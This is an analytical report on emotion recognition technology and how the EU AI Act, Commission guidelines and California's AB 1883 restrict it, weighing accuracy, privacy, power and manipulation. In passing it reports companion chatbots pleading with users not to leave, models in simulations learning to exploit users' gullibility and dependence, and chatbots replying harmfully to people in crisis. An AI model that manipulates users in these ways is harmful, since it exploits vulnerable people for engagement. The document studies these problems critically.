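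The band did not need to distinguish anger from fear, because pausing helps with both. It may not have needed to be very accurate either, since a message at a random moment might also make someone pause. A comparison with random alerts would show how much the sensor contributed. *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care* cites a systematic review in which most studies of wearable feedback reported a positive effect on stress, but there were too few studies for a firm conclusion.

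Whether chatbots should try to detect distress depends on what happens after a false alarm. Suppose 1% of conversations involve someone in serious distress, and a system detects 80% of these people but also flags 5% of everyone else. Only about 14% of the people it flags would be in distress. That accuracy is acceptable if the chatbot responds by asking how the person is and mentioning where to find help, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police or telling an employer.

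Some people in distress say so outright. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small percentage of companion app users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often gave inadequate or harmful replies. Better detection would not have helped those users, because they had already told the chatbot what was wrong.

Someone could also use a distress detector to manipulate people, since those it identifies may be the easiest to keep talking. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the detector's output out of advertising and out of any reward based on time spent in the app. Removing the detector would take away one way to identify companion app users who need help, and the app could still send pleading messages whenever users typed "goodbye".

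## Laws that restrict emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in education since 2 February 2025. For example, an employer in the EU may not run emotion recognition software on a job applicant's video interview. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. California passed its own ban in September 2026, which protects employees but apparently not applicants.

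### Faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not words

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act doesn't require this data to allow or confirm the person's unique identification, as a fingerprint does. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give gait, eye movements, heartbeats, brain activity and typing rhythm as examples of biometric data.

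These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The article that contains the ban prohibits AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education, without using the term "emotion recognition system" or mentioning biometric data. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act, and concludes that software inferring emotions from written text is outside it. This is probably the right reading, because the Act's explanation of the ban refers to biometric data, but a court could still apply the article literally.

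On the Commission's reading, an employer may analyse what employees type for signs of anger, but not how they type. This is odd, because words were the most informative signal in Koch and colleagues' study of felt emotion. EPIC, an American privacy group, lists text as a possible source for emotion recognition in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*.

The Act also separates emotions from physical states. Recital 18, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, lists happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction as examples of emotions, and excludes pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression or gesture, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. A broadcaster may therefore, according to the Commission, count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but a shop may not use software to conclude from a missing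 smile that an employee is unhappy. A company also cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude".

This is close to the distinction psychologists draw between coding a facial movement and interpreting it. But it protects workers less than it might seem to. If a supermarket paid a bonus to the cashiers who smiled most, its software would only need to count smiles, and the Commission's newsreader example suggests this would be legal. The cashiers would be under much the same pressure to look cheerful as if the software were meant to measure happiness.

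Systems that learn from people's reactions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the algebra tutor changes its teaching to make the student frown less, without ever producing a label such as "frustrated". Several of the experimental systems trained on reactions worked this way. The developer could argue that the tutor only responds to a movement. A regulator could answer that reducing frowns makes sense only if a frown stands for a feeling. The Commission's examples do not settle which argument is right.

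### Staff and customers, pupils and private learners

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to cover contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. A call centre may use voice analysis to track callers' anger, for example to help operators cope with difficult customers, but not to track the operators' own anger. Since both voices are on the same recording, the software has to separate them before it analyses either.

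The Commission considers software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls illegal, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict. It allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the people who decide on promotion never see the results and the results don't affect the working relationship.

In the EU, whether educational software may legally infer emotions can depend on who chose it. A language-learning app that infers its users' emotions is legal if people use it on their own, but not if a school or university requires it. The algebra student's school picked her tutor, so the tutor could not legally infer her frustration from her face. If she had subscribed to it herself, the ban would not apply, even though the inference would be no more accurate.

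Universities may use eye tracking to check whether a student in an online exam is looking at forbidden notes, but they may not use the camera to infer that she is anxious. A drama school can use emotion recognition in role-play exercises as long as the results do not affect anyone's marks.

### The medical and safety exceptions

The ban exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission thinks regulators should interpret this exception narrowly. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices. It does not cover monitoring employees' general wellbeing or software that looks for burnout or depression at work. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so a shop cannot rely on it to catch employees who steal.

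An employer may measure the anxiety of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if stress would create a specific danger. The measurement must be strictly necessary, so the employer has to check whether a less intrusive method would work. The employer may not use the data to judge performance. Employers do not need the exception to monitor lorry drivers for fatigue with cameras, because fatigue does not count as an emotion.

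Stress is harder to classify, since the word can describe a racing heart or a tense mood. The Commission treats general monitoring of stress levels at work as illegal. Its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems also covered smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to describe its stress score as a measure of physical strain, which would also be a more accurate description of Garmin's score.

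### Shops, games and police stations

Emotion recognition is legal in most other places, so advertisers can use it on shoppers and game developers can use it on players. The European Commission (2026) confirmed in its transparency guidelines that every emotion recognition system outside the ban counts as high-risk. People also have a right to know when someone is using such a system on them.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation delayed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the other rules on emotion recognition.

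| Rule | Where it applies | Start date | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Work and education | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | Any setting | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duty to inform people | All legal emotion recognition, except some policing | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Rules for high-risk systems | All legal emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Delayed from 2 August 2026 |

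For sixteen months, a shop has to tell customers that it is using emotion recognition, but the system's maker does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the requirements will cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

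Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to meet quality criteria for their training and test data, document how the system works and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The effect of the accuracy requirement on emotion recognition depends heavily on how "accuracy" is defined. Regulators could require companies to name the reference they measured accuracy against, and refuse to accept observers' labels as evidence for claims about feelings.

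*Article 50* imposes a modest duty to inform people. An organisation that uses an emotion recognition system has to tell people about it clearly, at the latest when they are first exposed to it. It does not have to explain why it is using the system, although data protection law may require that. Fines for breaching this duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The maximum for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7%, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

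The duty also does not require a warning that the system may be wrong. The Commission's example of good practice is a pop-up telling players that a game is recording their faces and "capturing their emotions". Since people tend to believe such claims, this wording could make the problem worse. "This game guesses your mood from your face and is often wrong" would be more accurate.

### The separate bans on manipulation

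Two other bans in the AI Act address manipulation directly and apply to customers as well as employees. One covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system aims to distort people's behaviour or has that effect, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

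Neither ban depends on whether the system reads emotions correctly. If an insurer used an emotion detector to pick out anxious people and frighten them into buying policies they could not afford, it could not defend itself by showing that the detector was usually wrong. Because the bans refer to effects, it is also harder for a developer to argue that nobody meant to manipulate users, though the word "purposefully" may mean that the first ban still requires intent.

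The requirement of significant harm excludes much of the behaviour that researchers have documented. If a companion app pleads with a user not to leave and keeps them chatting for another minute, a regulator would have trouble classifying that as significant harm, though the same tactic used every night for a year might qualify.

The list of vulnerabilities is also short. It omits loneliness, grief and temporary states such as panic, the conditions an emotion detector would be most useful for finding. It also leaves out gullibility and dependence on a chatbot, which models learned to exploit in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Only the first ban would protect people with these vulnerabilities, unless they were also children, disabled or in a difficult social or economic situation.

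### California's AB 1883

California's law became final on 30 September 2026. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states. It also forbids them to collect employees' neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity, even if no one infers emotions from the data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the default date for bills that do not set another, according to the California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

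This ban goes further than the EU's in one respect. It defines a workplace surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. An employer in California therefore breaks the law by running AI sentiment analysis on employees' emails to find out who is angry, whereas the Commission would consider this outside the EU ban.

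California's law is narrower in another respect, because it restricts the use of tools "on employees", whom it defines as people employed by an employer. The applicant in the video interview does not yet work for the company, so the company could apparently still use the software to label her angry in San Francisco, though not in Paris. The law does not protect students or customers either. It does cover public employers, including cities, school districts and the University of California.

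The exception for safety is unclear. The law does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever safety is the reason. An employee could reply that the final condition applies to safety tools too, so they are legal only if they do not infer emotions. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft clearly had the second meaning. Lawmakers removed the clear wording, which helps the employer's case a little, but a court will probably have to decide.

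Another exception covers work on aircraft, defence, space and national security when a federal law or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary. The text contains no separate medical exception.

Employers who break the law face a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The law does not define a violation, so the maximum for a company that monitored 1,000 employees would be $500,000 if each employee counted as one, or $500 if the whole programme did. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and can also ask a court to stop the surveillance and award punitive damages. An earlier version of the bill also let employees sue, but amendments in the state Senate removed that right, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The final text still lists employees among those who can recover a penalty, which looks like a remnant of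 the earlier version.

Earlier versions of the bill would also have restricted facial recognition, analysis of how people walk, and inferences about religion, disability or veteran status. Only the restrictions on emotion and neural data survived every round of amendments. The Assembly's analysis of one earlier version called the practices it covered "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable", which combines two objections that need not go together.

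### Data protection and the duty to notice distress

Where neither ban applies, companies still have to obey data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded service calls. The AI Act's ban would not have protected those customers, because they were not at work or in education. But data protection law does not list information about emotions among the especially sensitive kinds of data, such as health data, so a company may not have to treat a record of someone's moods as carefully as a record of their illnesses.

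Some governments also want AI systems to pay more attention to emotions. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed that providers of human-like AI services assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. The concern is reasonable because some users of companion apps tell a chatbot about a crisis and get a harmful answer.

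A company can comply with both such a duty and the EU's rules, but the EU's definition means that similar products face different requirements. A chatbot that detects despair only in what a user types is not an emotion recognition system under the AI Act. If it also analyses her voice for despair, it becomes one, and its provider has to meet the high-risk rules. The voice might add very little to the words, so some companies will probably avoid analysing it. That would do little harm if users say what is wrong, but it could matter for someone who insists in a flat voice that she is fine.

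In a school, voice analysis of this kind would be illegal unless it qualified for the medical or safety exception. Preventing suicide clearly protects life, but the Commission says that software intended to detect depression in education does not qualify. A school may find it hard to tell whether the product it wants to buy counts as suicide prevention or depression detection.

### Whether the bans depend on inaccuracy

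The EU gave its reasons in *Recital 44*, starting with serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because the expression of emotion varies across cultures and situations and even within one person. The recital lists their main shortcomings as "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues listed the same three shortcomings, in the same order, in their 2019 review of the evidence on faces. The recital does not name the review, but the Commission's guidelines cite it in a footnote.

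Their review covered only faces, while the law covers voices, heartbeats and typing as well. Extending the conclusion to these signals is reasonable on present evidence, since studies of voices and bodily signals have found similar weaknesses. The recital also omits validity, the fourth of Barrett's criteria. This is arguably the most important one for a regulator, who needs to know whether a product measures feelings at all.

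The recital concludes from these shortcomings that emotion recognition may discriminate against people and intrude on their rights. The conclusion about discrimination follows, because if software mistakes Black employees' expressions for anger more often than white employees', an employer who relies on it will treat Black employees unfairly. The conclusion about intrusion follows less easily, because a system that read emotions perfectly would be more intrusive than one that guessed. The recital then adds the imbalance of power at work and in education before calling for a ban.

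To see how much of this depends on inaccuracy, suppose a company builds a system that is always right. A call centre uses it on an operator who is furious with an abusive caller but stays polite. The system reports her anger to her manager, who gives her a worse appraisal. The report is correct, and the software may be equally accurate for every group of employees. Most people would still think something had gone wrong, because her employer pays her to be polite and she was.

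This argument from privacy and dignity gets stronger as the software improves. Defenders of the software can object that managers have always watched their employees' faces, and that a perfect system would at least be fairer than a manager who thinks every quiet employee is sulking. That objection is serious where emotion is relevant to the job. But the operator can hide her anger from a manager, who forgets, looks away and has other things to do, whereas a perfect system would detect it throughout her shift.

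People can choose to give up some privacy. Someone might happily let a perfect emotion detector watch her at home if it helped her argue less with her husband. An employee cannot choose as freely, because she may lose her job if she refuses, and a student who refuses may have to leave the course. This unequal power is a reason to ban a practice at work instead of allowing it with consent. That reason, too, applies however accurate the detector is. But it would not justify a ban on its own, because employers also have power over employees when they count sales or check working hours. A ban also needs a reason to think that emotions are more private than sales figures.

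Manipulation would also remain a concern if emotion recognition worked, and in most cases a greater one. But it is a stronger reason to restrict sellers and companion apps than to ban emotion recognition at work, because they have more to gain than employers from exploiting a moment of weakness.

Inaccuracy is the only one of the four reasons that better software could remove. It is also the strongest reason to act now, because if employers and schools rely on such software, people are already losing jobs and marks because of guesses. Regulators would struggle to limit sales to software that passes an accuracy test, as they can with thermometers. They would have to check the software against employees' own reports, and employees have good reason to hide their anger when their employer might find out. Until somebody solves that problem, a ban is easier to defend than a licensing scheme, because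 no product could properly qualify for a licence.

### Critics who find the bans too narrow

If emotion recognition is unscientific, it is just as unscientific when police use it. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that the EU expressed serious doubts about the technology but banned it "only in very delimited cases". He calls this a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should not wait for proof of harm before restricting a risky technology.

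Critics made the same complaint before the Act became law. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* describes an opinion piece by an anonymous writer who claimed to be an EU civil servant. The writer warned that police and migration officers could still use the technology, and gave the example of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to develop an AI lie detector for borders.

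Even if such a system were far more accurate than any that researchers have demonstrated, it would be almost useless for picking out individuals, because the people it looks for are rare. If one traveller in 10,000 is hiding something serious, and the system flags 80% of these people and 5% of everyone else, fewer than two in every thousand people it flags will be hiding something serious. Officers could treat a flag as a reason to ask one more question, but they would then have to question about 50,000 extra people for every million travellers, and some innocent travellers might miss their flights.

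Unequal power is also at least as good a reason to ban emotion recognition at borders as in offices, because an asylum seeker cannot choose a different police force the way a job applicant who dislikes the interview software can try another employer. Yet the EU protects people less from the police than from shops, since the duty to inform people does not apply to emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. The Commission says that general rules on police powers can be enough for this exemption, whereas the exemptions from the other disclosure duties in Article 50 require a law that explicitly authorises the police to act in secret.

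Secrecy makes errors harder to discover. For example, a traveller who does not know that software classified her as deceptive cannot explain that she was frightened of flying. Defenders of the exception can reply that a suspect who knows about a lie detector may try to fool it, and that police use still requires safeguards for people's rights. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, which may rule out some of these systems.

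### Critics who find the bans too broad

Other objections concern people whom emotion recognition might help. An employee might want software to warn her of burnout before she notices it herself, but under the Commission's guidelines, her employer may not provide it. The Commission's reason is understandable, because an employer who learns that she is close to burnout may decide not to promote her. But its exception for personal training suggests a less restrictive rule, which would allow a warning that only the employee can see. Her manager could still ask her to share the result, and might infer from a refusal that she is close to burnout.

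The Commission says that the medical exception covers software that helps autistic employees understand colleagues' emotions, or that makes a workplace more accessible to blind or deaf people. But it also limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices, which an ordinary phone app usually isn't. A company that wants to give a blind employee an app that describes faces may therefore not know whether the exception applies. It could avoid the question by choosing an app that reports a smile and leaves her to decide whether her colleague is happy.

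The colleagues also have an interest in this, since they did not ask for software to interpret their faces. An autistic employee who relies on a wrong label might apologise to someone who was only concentrating. The usual objection about unequal power is weaker here because a co-worker gets the result, not the employer. That changes if the app stores its results on a company server where a manager can look them up.
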